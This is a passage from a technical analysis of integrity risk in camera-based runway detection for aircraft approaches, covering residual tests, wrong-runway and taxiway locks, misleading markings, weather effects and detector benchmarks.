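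A rough calculation of how much widening there is to detect assumes a runway 45 m wide, a 3° approach path and an image 3,000 pixels across a 60° field of view. The far end is assumed to be 184 m too near in each case.

| Runway length | Distance to threshold | Downward shift | Outward shift | Combined misfit | Height error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 3 km | 2.4 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 6 m |
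| 3,000 m | 1 km | 2.1 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 1.0 pixel | 1 m |
| 1,000 m | 1 km | 9.0 pixels | 3.0 pixels | 4.1 pixels | 8 m |

With a σ of one pixel, none of these reaches the threshold of 4.8 pixels, and the first is too small to distinguish from noise. That is hard to reconcile with the clear separation across the whole validation set, where σ was typically about one pixel. Smaller uncertainties at the far corners, shorter runways or closer views could explain the difference, but Valentin and colleagues do not break the result down by any of these factors. The experiment is good evidence that the test works on a fault that visibly distorts the runway, but weak evidence that it works for long runways seen from far out, where the haze example in the previous section also escaped detection.

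### One bad image or a hundred

The test treats each image separately, but a navigation system uses many in succession. If one image in a series of 36 (six seconds at Daedalean's frame rate) gives a height that is 72 m wrong, a simple average is 2 m off and a median is practically unaffected. If all 36 images have the same error, both the average and the median are 72 m off. Averaging likewise did not remove the shift from haze.

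A Kalman filter behaves similarly. It predicts the next position from the aircraft's motion and can reject a measurement that is far from the prediction, which protects it against an isolated error. If the fault is present when the filter starts, the prediction is wrong too and the faulty measurements agree with it. The filter may then reject the first correct measurements.

Monitors that compare successive outputs have the same limitation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes some that check for boxes with an unusual position or proportions, and others that react when an object suddenly appears or vanishes. Forsberg and colleagues also propose a history monitor. These can flag a detector that switches between the runway and a road, but not one that stays on the road. Faults can also begin or end gradually. In the first two rows of the table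 above, the height error shrinks from 6 m to 1 m while the aircraft flies 2 km. At 70 m/s, the error changes by less than 0.2 m/s, which could pass for a small error in the measured descent rate.

A check based on a different principle is more promising against a persistent fault. Forsberg and colleagues suggest finding the runway's outline with conventional image processing instead of a neural network. This could catch a corner that the network misplaces in every image, unless the scene misleads both methods.

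Combining images can also make the residual test more sensitive. If the noise is independent from image to image, averaging the residuals of 36 images reduces the noise to a sixth of a pixel. The 1.0-pixel misfit in the second row of the table is then six standard deviations, enough to exceed the threshold, but the 0.4-pixel misfit in the first row still does not exceed it. However, waiting for more images delays the alert, and a test this sensitive also reacts to small, harmless constant errors, such as a slightly inaccurate camera calibration. Averaging cannot reveal faults that leave no misfit, and the hardest of these to deal with are those that move all four corners together.

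### What the benchmarks measure

Published tests of runway detectors rarely include the miss rate, but average precision puts an upper limit on it. Average precision cannot be higher than the share of runways found, so a detector that scores 97% missed at most 3% of the runways.

| Test | Conditions | Average precision | Missed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bougacha and colleagues, 50% overlap | 53,610 runways inside the domain, synthetic images, clear weather | 96.7% | 3.3% |
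| The same detector, 75% overlap | The same | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| Zouzou and colleagues, YOLOv5 | LARD test set, real and synthetic images, one labelled runway in each | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Zouzou and colleagues, YOLOv6 | The same | 98.1% | 1.9% |

These limits apply when the system accepts every box used to compute the score. If it requires a higher confidence, it misses more runways. The second row also shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how a miss is defined, since a detector that finds nearly every runway may still locate many of them only approximately.

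False detections are harder to count. The detector in the first row produced 80,002 boxes, and at most 58,242 of them could match a runway inside the domain or in the band around it, so more than a quarter were surplus. Some of the surplus may be second boxes on the same runway or boxes on runways further outside the domain, so this fraction is not the rate at which the detector mistakes roads for runways.

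The definitions used in an evaluation can erase the distinction between a missed runway and a misplaced one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses 2,212 synthetic LARD images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training, plus 15 artificially degraded versions of each image. A detection counts as correct only with at least 70% overlap, so a box on the right runway with 65% overlap counts as both a false detection and a missed runway. Either error makes the whole image wrong. This scoring is adequate for testing monitors that accept or reject whole images, but it gives no separate figures for continuity and integrity.

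The same study sets its confidence threshold at 0.695, using a method that usually seeks the best balance between false detections and misses. Theau and Ducoffe use 0.25. Neither value is derived from a risk budget. The budget described earlier requires wrong outputs to be nearly 300 times rarer than lost ones, which favours a much stricter threshold than an even balance would.

Two detectors of different design might be used to check each other. Zouzou and colleagues plotted YOLOv5's overlap scores against YOLOv6's on the same images and found no clear correlation. This is encouraging, but it concerns the precision of mostly good boxes, and the two detectors could still fail together on a difficult scene.

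Estimating the risk per approach from an error rate per image also requires knowing how long the errors last. Suppose the corners are badly wrong in one image out of 10,000. The final approach contains about 900 images, so if the errors are isolated, about one approach in 11 contains a bad image, and the filter can discard it. If the errors come in runs of ten seconds, only about one approach in 670 is affected, but on that approach the filter follows the wrong position. The LARD 2.0 benchmark cannot be used to distinguish between these cases, because each of its images shows a separate, randomly chosen pose. Measuring how long errors last requires continuous recordings of real approaches, with an independent record of the aircraft's position.

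## Locking on to the wrong runway or a taxiway

The most common reason all four corners are wrong together is that they belong to another runway. The network can then locate every corner accurately, and the solver will still compute a wrong position.

San Francisco's parallel runways 28L (left) and 28R (right) are 750 feet (229 m) apart, according to the airport's website. This is almost six times the Category I horizontal alert limit of 40 m. If an aircraft is lined up with 28R but the system locks on to 28L, the detected corners lie to the left of where the corners of 28R should be, so the solver places the aircraft 229 m to the right of 28R's centreline. An autopilot following this output turns left and settles on the approach to 28L, while the display shows the aircraft centred on 28R.

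If an aircraft locks on to the wrong runway, another aircraft may already be there. At San Francisco, pairs of arrivals used to fly parallel approaches side by side in clear weather. The FAA has since prohibited this and now requires staggered approaches, as AirlineGeeks reported in *FAA Limits Parallel Approaches in San Francisco* (2026). Staggering makes a collision less likely but does not reduce how often an aircraft locks on to the wrong runway.

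### Why every corner fits

A camera image depends only on where each point lies relative to the camera. Let X be the surveyed position of a corner of the intended runway, p the position of the camera, and d the displacement from the intended runway to a parallel one of the same size. The matching corner of the parallel runway is at X + d, and its position relative to the camera is

(X + d) − p = X − (p − d)

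The right-hand side describes the intended runway as a camera at p − d would see it. The pose p − d, with the orientation unchanged, therefore reproduces all four corners exactly. The residual contains only ordinary noise, so the residual test passes. Attitude from inertial sensors does not help, because the computed attitude is already correct.

In an image 3,000 pixels across with a 60° field of view, taken 3 km before the threshold, the near corners of 28L are about 198 pixels from where those of 28R would be, and the far corners are about 90 pixels off. These errors trigger no alarm, even though a combined misfit of only 4.8 pixels would trigger one in the earlier example.

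Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no misfit. A parallel runway is such a case, because its spacing from the intended runway determines the errors of all four corners. Correlated errors leave no misfit only when a change of pose would produce the same error pattern. The misplaced far end they consider also moves two corners in a fixed ratio, but it leaves some misfit because no change of pose would move the corners in the same way.

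No finite protection level can cover such a fault. If the residual test is the only safeguard, wrong-runway locks must occur in fewer than 1.6 in ten million approaches (about one in six million), which is the whole fault budget. They would use up that budget if they made up just one in a thousand of the vision faults in Thys and colleagues' risk allocation.

### One aircraft in two approach cones

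Checking that the aircraft is inside the declared domain does not reliably separate the runways either. LARD 2.0 allows a lateral angle of 3° from the threshold. If the two thresholds are level with each other, an aircraft on the centreline of 28R is also within 3° of 28L at any distance beyond

229 m / tan 3° ≈ 4.4 km

The domain begins at 6 km, so the aircraft spends the first 1.6 km, or about 23 seconds at 70 m/s, in both domains. In the extended band, which allows up to 6°, the overlap continues to about 2.2 km.

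The training labels reflect this overlap. Bougacha and colleagues label every runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft, all with the single class "runway", so a detector that draws boxes around both 28L and 28R is working as trained. Its confidence score measures how much something looks like a runway, so choosing the box with the highest score is close to choosing at random.

Inside 4.4 km, the check would reject a computed position 229 m off the centreline. But if the lock began earlier, the aircraft may by then have followed the guidance across to 28L. Its computed position would then be on the centreline of 28R, and the check would pass for the rest of the descent.

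### Heading, size and painted numbers

A compass can rule out runways that point in another direction, but it cannot distinguish between parallel runways. San Francisco's other pair of runways is perpendicular to 28L and 28R, so locking on to one of them would produce a heading error of about 90°.

Runway dimensions are of limited help in telling these surfaces apart. *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), an incident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists 28R as 3,618 m long and 28L as 3,469 m long, both 61 m wide. Taxiway C, which runs parallel to them on the right of 28R, is 3,758 m long and 23 m wide. The table gives a rough calculation of what happens when the software expects 28R but the corners belong to 28L or taxiway C. The calculation uses the same camera as before and a 3° approach path, measures distance from the near end of the detected surface,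 and treats the taxiway as a plain rectangle.

| Surface detected | True distance and height | Computed distance and height | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway 28L | 3.0 km, 173 m | 3.0 km, 169 m | 0.4 pixels |
| Runway 28L | 1.0 km, 68 m | 1.0 km, 68 m | 0.8 pixels |
| Taxiway C | 3.0 km, 173 m | 8.9 km, 980 m | 3 pixels |
| Taxiway C | 1.0 km, 68 m | 2.8 km, 265 m | 9 pixels |

The 149 m difference in length between the runways is useless for telling them apart. Even at 1 km, the software would have to average about 36 images for the misfit to reach the alarm threshold, and a slightly inaccurate camera calibration could produce a misfit of the same size.

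The taxiway is easier to reject, but the residual test rejects it only within about 2 km. Because the taxiway is much narrower than the expected runway, the solver treats it as a wide runway seen from far away and high up. A barometric altimeter would reveal the error immediately, since the computed height is more than five times the true one.

The altimeter check also catches most roads mistaken for a runway. If the system mistakes a road 15 m wide for a runway 45 m wide, the aircraft appears roughly three times as far away and three times as high as it is. The check fails if the road, or the strip that the network outlines, is about as wide as the runway. The system then needs to know where the aircraft is to tell the two apart.

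The painted designator identifies the runway directly, but a camera can read it only late in the approach. At a decision height of 200 feet, about 860 m before the threshold, a character 18 m long on the ground is only about 4 pixels tall in the same image, because the camera views it at a shallow angle. It reaches 10 pixels at about 420 m. A system that shrinks its crop to 128 × 128 pixels, as Daedalean's does, would leave the character less than 2 pixels tall at decision height. Reading the number would require a separate full-resolution crop of the threshold, probably from a camera with a longer lens, and paint in good condition.

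### How good a prior position has to be

The most direct way to tell parallel runways apart is to use an independent estimate of the aircraft's position, called a prior position. The camera measurement gives two possible positions 229 m apart laterally, one if the detected corners belong to 28R and the other if they belong to 28L. The software chooses the one closer to the prior position. This works even if the aircraft is off the centreline, and the choice is wrong only if the prior position is off by more than half the spacing, or 114 m, towards the wrong alternative.

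If the sideways error of the prior follows a bell curve centred on zero, the probability that it exceeds 5.2 standard deviations in a given direction is one in ten million. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 114 m / 5.2, or about 22 m. Errors in the camera's sideways measurement lower this limit.

The limit is in direct proportion to the spacing:

| Layout | Spacing | Largest standard deviation |
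|---|---|---|
| Seattle–Tacoma, runway 16L and parallel taxiway B | 124 m | 12 m |
| San Francisco, runways 28L and 28R | 229 m | 22 m |
| Minimum for side-by-side arrivals in poor visibility | 1,311 m | 126 m |

The taxiway spacing is from the NTSB report, and the minimum of 4,300 feet in the last row is the one SFO gives.

Relaxing the required probability gains little. If the designers could show that the detector locks on to the wrong runway on no more than one approach in 100, the prior could fail a hundred times as often, but its standard deviation could still be no more than about 27 m. A better option is to let the system withhold its output in doubtful cases. With a standard deviation of 30 m, the system could accept only positions within 73 m of the prior. The chance of accepting the wrong runway would again be one in ten million, but the system would also reject the correct runway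 on about one approach in 67. It can make this check early in the approach, when a rejection reduces availability rather than continuity.

These figures assume that errors stay normally distributed beyond five standard deviations, which is as hard to prove for a prior position as for pixel errors. A navigation source that is usually accurate to 20 m therefore also needs its own integrity claim, with a lateral protection level below 114 m.

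Thys and colleagues suggest using an external position to restrict where in the image the system searches for the runway. This also requires a heading, because the software has to predict the direction in which the runway will appear. At 6 km, a heading error of 1° shifts the predicted location by about 105 m, almost half the spacing of the San Francisco runways. Comparing the external position with the solver's output avoids this problem, because the solver estimates the heading from the image.

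### When satellite navigation is what has failed

A working satellite receiver normally meets the 22 m limit easily. But in the design proposed by Thys and colleagues, the camera takes over when the system declares satellite navigation out of service, leaving the aircraft to navigate by camera, inertial sensors and barometric altimeter. The altimeter cannot distinguish two runways at the same elevation, so the prior has to come from the inertial sensors or from something outside this design.

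If the satellite signals fail briefly during the approach, the inertial sensors can carry the last good position forward. A sideways velocity error of 0.2 m/s at that moment causes a position error of 22 m after 110 seconds and 30 m over the full 150 seconds of the final approach. It is safer to identify the runway while the satellite position is still good and then track it from image to image. The system must not drop that choice after a brief gap in detection and start again with whichever runway has the highest score.

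If the aircraft has been without satellite navigation since long before the approach, the inertial position is not accurate enough to identify the runway. At a drift of one nautical mile per hour, a common figure for airliner equipment, the error reaches 22 m in about 43 seconds. After an hour it is many times the spacing between the runways. A radio aid, where one still exists, or the crew must then identify the runway. Otherwise the system should not offer a position at airports with close parallel runways.

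Spoofing is more dangerous than an outage because the receiver continues to provide a plausible position. If undetected false signals shift that position sideways by more than 114 m, the software selects the wrong runway. The system may later detect the spoofing and switch to the camera, but the camera branch is already tracking the wrong runway.

In their risk allocation, Thys and colleagues treat satellite failures and vision failures as mutually exclusive, because only one branch supplies the position at a time. This assumption does not hold if the camera branch uses the satellite position to choose the runway. The threat model then needs an entry for a satellite fault that causes a wrong-runway lock.

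### Matching the whole airport

A camera often has more than one runway in view. On an approach to 28R, a camera pointing straight ahead with a 60° field of view keeps the threshold of 28L in view until the aircraft is about 400 m from the 28R threshold. If the software locates both runways, it can match all eight corners to the airport map at once. By the counting rule in the previous section, the residual test can then detect up to five faulty corners, so it can detect that all four corners of one runway are wrong as long as the other runway's are right.

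The distance between two surfaces is also much more distinctive than their individual shapes. If the software mistook a runway and a taxiway 124 m apart for two runways 229 m apart, a rough calculation at 3 km shows that even the best-fitting pose would leave a misfit of more than 20 pixels. The pattern would be ambiguous only at an airport with three or more similar, equally spaced surfaces.

This method fails if the software identifies runways only by their order, for instance by taking the right-hand runway as 28R. When one runway is dark, closed or hidden by haze, the software counts the next surface along in its place. A pilot made this mistake at San Francisco in 2017.

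### How pilots have lined up with the wrong surface

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 was cleared to land on runway 28R but lined up with taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The Airbus A320 passed over the first at 100 feet and came down to about 60 feet over the second, an estimated 10 to 20 feet above that aircraft's tail, before it began to climb.

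Runway 28L had closed at 23:00 for construction, and its lights were off. Both pilots had received a notice of the closure, but it had little effect on what they expected to see. The captain mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. He made the final turn towards the taxiway about 6.7 km from the airport's seawall, before an approach would enter the LARD 2.0 domain.

Much of what the crew could see supported the mistake:

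- Two of the airliners on the taxiway had wingspans of about 200 feet (61 m), the same as the width of 28R, so their wingtip lights resembled the lights along a runway's edges.
- Their flashing red beacons resembled approach lights.
- The runway and approach lights on 28R were what the crew would have expected to see on 28L.
- The lights beside 28R that show whether an aircraft is on the correct descent path were also visible from the approach to the taxiway.

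If a network located runway corners from lights at night, the wingtip lights in this scene could lead it to detect a "runway" 61 m wide. The altimeter check that rejects a narrow taxiway would then no longer work.

Other evidence, including green centreline lights and flashing yellow guard lights, also showed that the surface was a taxiway. The pilots later remembered seeing green lights but had continued the approach. The NTSB attributes this to expectation bias, the tendency to overlook signs that contradict what one expects, and found that fatigue made it worse. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours.

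Other people's checks did not correct the error in time. When the crew asked about lights on the runway, the controller looked at 28R, which was empty, and confirmed that they could land. His display showed the aircraft slightly to the right of the centreline, which he considered normal for this approach.

Delta flight 521 had landed on 28R about four minutes earlier with the help of independent guidance. Its pilots had also doubted which surface was the runway, but they followed the lateral guidance from their navigation system and then recognized the painted "28R" at a height of about 300 feet. The Air Canada crew had not tuned the ILS, which would have provided similar guidance. The two flights illustrate the value of a prior position, though they are too few to prove it.

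Poor lighting also contributed to errors at other airports. At Pullman, Washington, in December 2017, the runway lights were out of service and an airliner landed on the parallel taxiway. The crew perceived the taxiway's blue edge lights as dim white ones. At Philadelphia in August 2018, a business jet lined up with a taxiway and flew over four airliners. Two sets of lights that help pilots find the runway and judge their descent were out of service. The same error can also happen in daylight, as it did when a Boeing 737 landed on a taxiway at Seattle in December 2015.

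Crews have also landed at the wrong airport. In January 2014, a Boeing 737 bound for runway 14 at Branson, Missouri, landed on runway 12 at a smaller airport nearby. The runway numbers imply a heading difference of roughly 20°, which a compass check should detect. A threat model that lists only the surfaces at the destination would omit this case.

A cockpit alert for such mistakes already exists. The NTSB had Honeywell simulate its system with data from the Air Canada flight, and the system warned of a taxiway at 235 feet, early enough for a safer go-around. But the system requires GPS, which the Air Canada aircraft did not have, so it would not protect a flight relying on its camera after satellite navigation had failed. Honeywell's systems can also announce the number of the runway ahead, but the crew still has to compare it with the clearance. In 2018, the NTSB knew of no automated system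 that had reliably shown whether an aircraft was lined up with the runway it was cleared for.

### What the human record says about a network

The FAA attributed 75% of wrong-surface landings to parallel runways, according to August 2018 figures cited by the NTSB. General aviation, which covers most private flying, accounted for 85% of the landings, and 85% occurred at airports with small or medium-sized control towers.

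These are shares of known events, not probabilities per approach. To estimate how much parallel runways or general aviation increase the risk, we would also need to know what share of all approaches each accounts for. The figures cover only landings, so they would not include Air Canada 759, whose crew went around.

Even a reliable error rate for pilots would not apply to a neural network. Fatigue and a forgotten notice contributed to the San Francisco incident, but neither affects a detector. However, a detector may confuse surfaces that no pilot would, such as a runway and a road with similar edges.

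A network's errors would also be distributed differently from those of human crews. Nine aircraft landed normally on 28R between the closure of 28L and the Air Canada approach, so one crew in ten lined up with the taxiway. If all ten aircraft had carried copies of the same network, a scene that misled one copy would probably have misled several. An average error rate over many airports could therefore hide one airport where the system often fails under certain lighting.

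Cases where human pilots lined up with the wrong runway or a taxiway are useful for choosing which scenes to test, but they do not provide the probability that the threat model needs for each entry. Scenes drawn from these cases include two parallel runways with one dark, aircraft queuing on a lit taxiway, bright construction lights beside the runway, and runway lights out of service. Most of these scenes are outside the LARD 2.0 domain.

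### A runway change after the approach was loaded

A controller may switch an aircraft from one parallel runway to the other late in the approach. At San Francisco, the FAA's *Quiet Bridge Visual Approach Runway 28L/R* (2018) covers both 28L and 28R. An aircraft going around from 28L turns left to a heading of 265°, while one going around from 28R flies a heading of 280°.

Suppose the crew has loaded 28R, the controller changes the clearance to 28L, and nobody updates the camera system. If the system has no prior position, it may lock on to 28L as the aircraft turns towards it. The computed position is then 229 m wrong, but the guidance leads to the runway where the aircraft is now cleared to land. If the system has a good prior position, it rejects 28L, locks on to 28R and calculates an accurate position, but its guidance leads to 28R, for which the aircraft is no longer cleared.

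Only the first case counts toward integrity risk, which concerns position errors. The second is more dangerous because another aircraft may be using 28R, but a better detector or prior position would not prevent it, since every measurement is already correct. The designers can assume that the loaded runway is always the cleared one, but the threat model must then state this assumption and name who is responsible for ensuring it. In practice, this requires either a crew procedure for every runway change or a function that compares the loaded runway with the clearance.

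## Unfamiliar markings and degraded images as causes of faults

A camera system can identify the right runway and still calculate a wrong position. The painted markings may not match the points in the runway database, or fog, glare or dirt may keep the network from finding those points. Many of these errors distort the runway's shape so little that they pass the residual test.

### Markings that move the end of the runway

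In the United States, runway markings are white, while yellow marks taxiways and pavement that aircraft must not use. The FAA's *Section 3. Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, part of its manual for pilots, describes several markings that could lead a network to put the end of a runway in the wrong place:

| Marking | Meaning | Possible effect on the corners |
|---|---|---|
| White threshold bar, 3 m deep, across the runway | The part available for landing begins here | The network ignores the bar and marks the end of the pavement |
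| White arrows leading to such a bar | Displaced threshold: aircraft may take off from this stretch but not land on it from this direction | The near corners move towards the aircraft by the length of the stretch |
| Yellow chevrons | Pavement in line with the runway that aircraft may not use | The near or far corners move outwards to the end of that pavement |
| Temporary white bar | Relocated threshold: the airport has closed the stretch before the bar | The near corners stay at the old threshold, or move to the new one while the database still holds the old one |
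| Yellow crosses | Closed runway | Perhaps none, but aircraft must not land |

A displaced threshold is normally permanent, but a relocated one may last from a few hours to several months. The airport announces a relocation in a notice such as "10/28 W 900 CLSD", which means that the western 900 feet (274 m) of runway 10/28 are closed. The lights on the closed stretch stay off, but the old paint may remain. A network could therefore detect the old threshold by day and the new one at night.

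Crosses are also an unreliable sign of closure. When a runway closes permanently, the airport removes the threshold markings and runway number and paints crosses at both ends and every 1,000 feet. A temporarily closed runway has crosses only at the ends, and sometimes has no visual sign of closure. The system therefore needs the airport's notices to confirm that a runway is open, however well the network recognizes crosses.

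Ordinary runways also differ in their markings. Only runways for precision approaches need side stripes and touchdown zone markings, and some small runways have no threshold stripes. Where threshold stripes are present, their number is either fixed at eight or varies from four to 16 with the runway's width. A runway with eight stripes could therefore be 30 m wide if the number varies with width, or wider if it is fixed, so counting the stripes does not confirm the width.

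The FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020) is mandatory only for projects with certain kinds of federal funding. It also lets airports delay some changes, such as a new rule for centring the runway number, until they next repaint. Training images from a few recently painted airports would miss some of the resulting variation in markings.

### An unlearned marking and an outdated database

A marking the network has not learned and an outdated database can cause errors of similar size, but they need separate entries in the threat model because the faults occur at different steps. The unlearned marking causes the network to put a corner in the wrong place. When the database is outdated, the network locates every corner correctly, but the software pairs the corners with coordinates that no longer apply.

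LARD 2.0 defines a runway's corners as the outer corners of its threshold stripes. Bougacha and colleagues had to locate these corners again because the open runway database they started from was usually a few metres off, and sometimes more where an airport had repainted its markings. They placed a virtual camera directly above each threshold, trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled views and converted its detections into coordinates. A network trained on these labels should place the corners at a displaced threshold, because that is where the stripes are. If the aircraft's database holds the ends of the pavement instead, even a perfect detection leads to a wrong position.

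Engineers can find markings the network has not learned by testing it on labelled images, and can correct the fault by retraining. Neither step helps when a runway's database record is outdated, because the detected corners still match their labels. The error recurs on every approach to that runway until someone updates the record. Navigation databases usually follow a 28-day cycle, so a short closure can begin and end between two updates.

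In *PASS*, engineers can reproduce the database fault in simulation by changing the stored runway without changing the rendered one. If they change both together, they create another runway rather than a mismatch.

### A displaced threshold taken as the runway end

How large the error becomes depends on the length of the displaced stretch. Take a runway with 3,000 m of pavement, 45 m wide, whose landing threshold lies 274 m beyond the start of the pavement. The camera is 3,000 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, and the aircraft follows a 3° path to the displaced threshold. The far corners are correct. A rough calculation with all six pose values unknown gives these results:

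| Near corners in the image | Near corners in the database | Distance to landing threshold | Along-track error | Height error | Combined misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced threshold | End of the pavement | 3 km | 260 m too far back | 10 m too low | 0.6 pixels |
| Displaced threshold | End of the pavement | 1 km | 270 m too far back | 2 m too low | 1.5 pixels |
| End of the pavement | Displaced threshold | 3 km | 260 m too far forward | 10 m too high | 0.7 pixels |
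| End of the pavement | Displaced threshold | 1 km | 270 m too far forward | 1 m too high | 1.8 pixels |

The first two rows describe a database mismatch and the last two an unlearned marking. In both cases, the along-track error is almost the full displacement. The solver relies mainly on the near end of the runway, which looks larger and so determines the distance more precisely. This leaves a small misfit at the far end. No misfit comes close to the earlier example's alarm threshold of 4.8 pixels. Averaging the residuals of 36 images would reveal the fault at 1 km but not at 3 km.

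The last two rows are the more dangerous. When the computed position is 270 m too far forward, the planned path at that point is about 14 m lower than at the aircraft's true position. At 1 km, the guidance brings the aircraft about 16 m below its intended path, although the computed height is only 1 m wrong. At 3 km, the lower path and the height error together put the aircraft about 23 m too low. Airports often displace a threshold because obstacles stand under the approach, so the aircraft would be low where it needs the extra height. A check that compares only the height error with the vertical alert limit would miss this at 1 km. The threat model has to include the along-track error and its effect on the planned height.

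A relocated threshold can also make the guidance wrong even when the position is correct. If the old paint is still visible and the database still holds the old threshold, the detected corners match the stored coordinates, and the aircraft flies an accurate approach to a closed stretch of runway. As with a late runway change, a better detector cannot prevent this.

Even small sideways changes in the paint can matter. If an airport repaints the side stripes 1 m further in on each side and the network marks the stripes, the runway looks 43 m wide instead of 45 m. At 3 km, the solver then puts the aircraft about 150 m too far away and 13 m too high, again with a misfit well below one pixel. A shift of a few metres along the runway would matter far less.

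### Weather, light and the camera

Poor images can remove the output, widen the scatter of the errors or shift the corners. A single physical cause can do all three, depending on its strength:

| Cause | Main effect | Corners most likely to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, heavy rain | Removes the output | None |
| Thin fog, haze, light rain | Widens the error and biases some corners | Both far corners |
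| Low sun | Removes the output in strong glare, otherwise widens the error | Both corners on one side, if a shadow runs along the edge |
| Night lighting | Removes the output if the network has not learned runway lights | All four, if the lights are not where the paint is |
| Snow | Removes the output, or biases it if the airport has cleared only a strip | All four |
| Wet surface | Widens the error through reflections | One or more |
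| Dirt or drops on the lens | Removes the output or widens the error | One, or all those behind a large drop |
| Motion blur | Widens the error | All four, if the time stamp does not match the exposure |
| Camera misalignment | Biases the measurement | All four |

These effects follow from the physics and the viewing geometry. Only tests can determine which of them a particular network produces.

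Fog and haze weaken contrast with distance. By the usual definition, the visibility V is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its original contrast. In uniform haze, the share that remains at distance d is

contrast = 0.05^(d/V)

Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs at least 10% of the original contrast to find a runway end. When visibility is 7.2 km, it can detect the runway up to 5.5 km ahead. At 3 km before the threshold, it would therefore miss the last 500 m of a 3,000 m runway. In the earlier haze example, the same loss put the aircraft about 18 m too low. US rules allow most visual flight in visibilities down to about 5 km, so a pilot might not consider this bad weather.

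In fog with a visibility of 550 m, runway paint seen from an aircraft at decision height, 860 m before the threshold, keeps less than 1% of its contrast. Lights remain visible from further away, but a network that depends on paint would probably detect nothing.

Low sun is a problem mainly on particular runways at particular times. On a runway with a true heading of 280°, a forward-facing camera looks almost straight at the sunset around the equinoxes. The far end of the runway is closest to the horizon in the image, so glare is likely to hide it first. A long shadow beside the runway can also look like the runway edge and shift both detected corners on that side.

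At night, the network may mark the runway edge lights instead of the runway edges. The lights may stand up to 3 m outside the edges, so if the database holds the edges, a 45 m runway can look 51 m wide. From 3 km, the solver then puts the aircraft about 370 m too close and 31 m too low, with a misfit of about one pixel. The network has found the lights correctly, so this is another mismatch between image and database, and it appears only after dark. If the airport clears snow from a strip narrower than the runway, the aircraft can instead appear too far away and too high.

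Dirt on a lens stays in one place in the image while the runway grows and moves behind it, so it can hide one corner of the runway for many seconds and then another. Thys and colleagues allow the vision equipment to lose its output on one approach in ten, partly because of dirt and water drops, and suggest using three sensors to compensate. Three sensors help against dirt on one lens but much less against rain, which can cover all the lenses.

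Motion blur depends on the exposure time and how fast the aircraft rotates. If the aircraft turns or pitches at 5° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, each corner smears over about 2.3 pixels. If the time stamp refers to the middle of the exposure, the blur mostly widens the spread of the errors. Otherwise, it shifts all the corners in the same direction, as a misaligned camera would.

The effect of such a shift depends on where the system gets its attitude. If the solver calculates all six pose values, a shift of all four corners mostly changes the computed attitude and hardly affects the position. If inertial sensors supply the attitude, the shift changes the computed position instead. For the same runway at 3 km, a 0.1° pitch error in the camera mount then changes the computed height by about 13 m and the distance by about 130 m, with a misfit of only 1.5 pixels. Inertial attitude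 lets the residual test check for two faulty corners instead of one, as shown earlier, but makes the position depend on how precisely mechanics have aligned the camera.

Errors in the camera's optical constants are less harmful. A 1% error in focal length shifts the distance estimate by about 32 m and the height estimate by about 1 m. But *Integrity of Visual Navigation* notes that some calibration bias remains in every measurement and that an integrity monitor usually cannot ignore it. Even the virtual cameras in *PASS* had an average misfit of 0.54 pixels after calibration.

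### Weather on one approach in 20

Thys and colleagues assume that weather stops the camera from measuring anything on one approach in 20. They count this as a loss of continuity because the camera is a backup to satellite navigation. Fog over the runway therefore interrupts the guidance only if the satellite service also fails during the last 15 seconds, when the crew needs the backup.

The budget allows external causes to interrupt the guidance on eight in 100,000 approaches. If the satellite signals fail on at most one in 1,000, the camera can be unavailable on eight in 100. Weather accounts for five of these, leaving three for false alarms, the same figure that Thys and colleagues give for the continuity risk of the vision branch. With one residual test per second, each test could raise a false alarm about once in 500 times. Four corners with the usual error of one pixel would need an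 alarm threshold of only 3.5 pixels, compared with 4.9 at the same test rate for a camera system that must meet the continuity limit on its own.

Neither this budget nor its stricter residual test can safely be applied to every airport. The figure of one approach in 20 is an assumption, and an average would hide large differences between places and seasons. If fog blocks the camera's view on one winter approach in five, weather alone uses more than twice the camera's whole allowance. Thys and colleagues also count night flights with ordinary cameras among the conditions that prevent a measurement. At many airports, far more than one approach in 20 takes place at night, so the figure makes sense only for a system that works in the dark.

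The figure cannot be used to estimate integrity risk, which comes from approaches where the network finds four corners in a poor image. Suppose these degraded approaches are as common as approaches with no measurement, one in 20. Thys and colleagues assume a vision fault on 1.6 approaches in 10,000. To stay within that rate, the system could have a fault on only about one in 310 degraded approaches, even if it never had one in clear weather.

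### Experiments at night and across simulators

Runway detectors trained only on daytime images can lose most of their performance at night. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports. They trained others on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator, either alone or combined with the real images. The simulated images covered 199 airports, and half were night scenes. They tested every detector on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images, both sets from the same eight airports, none of which appeared in training.

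| Training images | Average precision by day | Average precision at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.60% | 15.21% |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55% | 43.22% |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77% | 43.38% |
| Both, with an added step that aligns real and simulated runways | 67.50% | 43.75% |

The scores are averages over overlaps from 50% to 95%, so they are lower than the earlier scores at 50% overlap. Because the day and night images come from the same airports, a different choice of runways does not explain the drop.

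Simulated night images seem to account for most of the recovery. The simulated set also contains ten times as many airports, which could have helped too, and Chigot and colleagues do not give night scores for detectors trained only on simulated daylight. But the simulated set was no better than the real one by day, so the extra airports are unlikely to explain a gain of 28 percentage points at night. The added alignment step, which makes the network represent real and simulated runways more similarly, gained less than half a point at night, which is too small a difference to mean much on 200 images from eight airports.

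The experiment is less informative about integrity because average precision does not separate missing outputs from wrong ones. In one example image, the detector trained on real daylight images found nothing, which would affect only continuity. The test did not measure corner positions, so it cannot show how often a detector that finds the runway at night misplaces the runway's ends.

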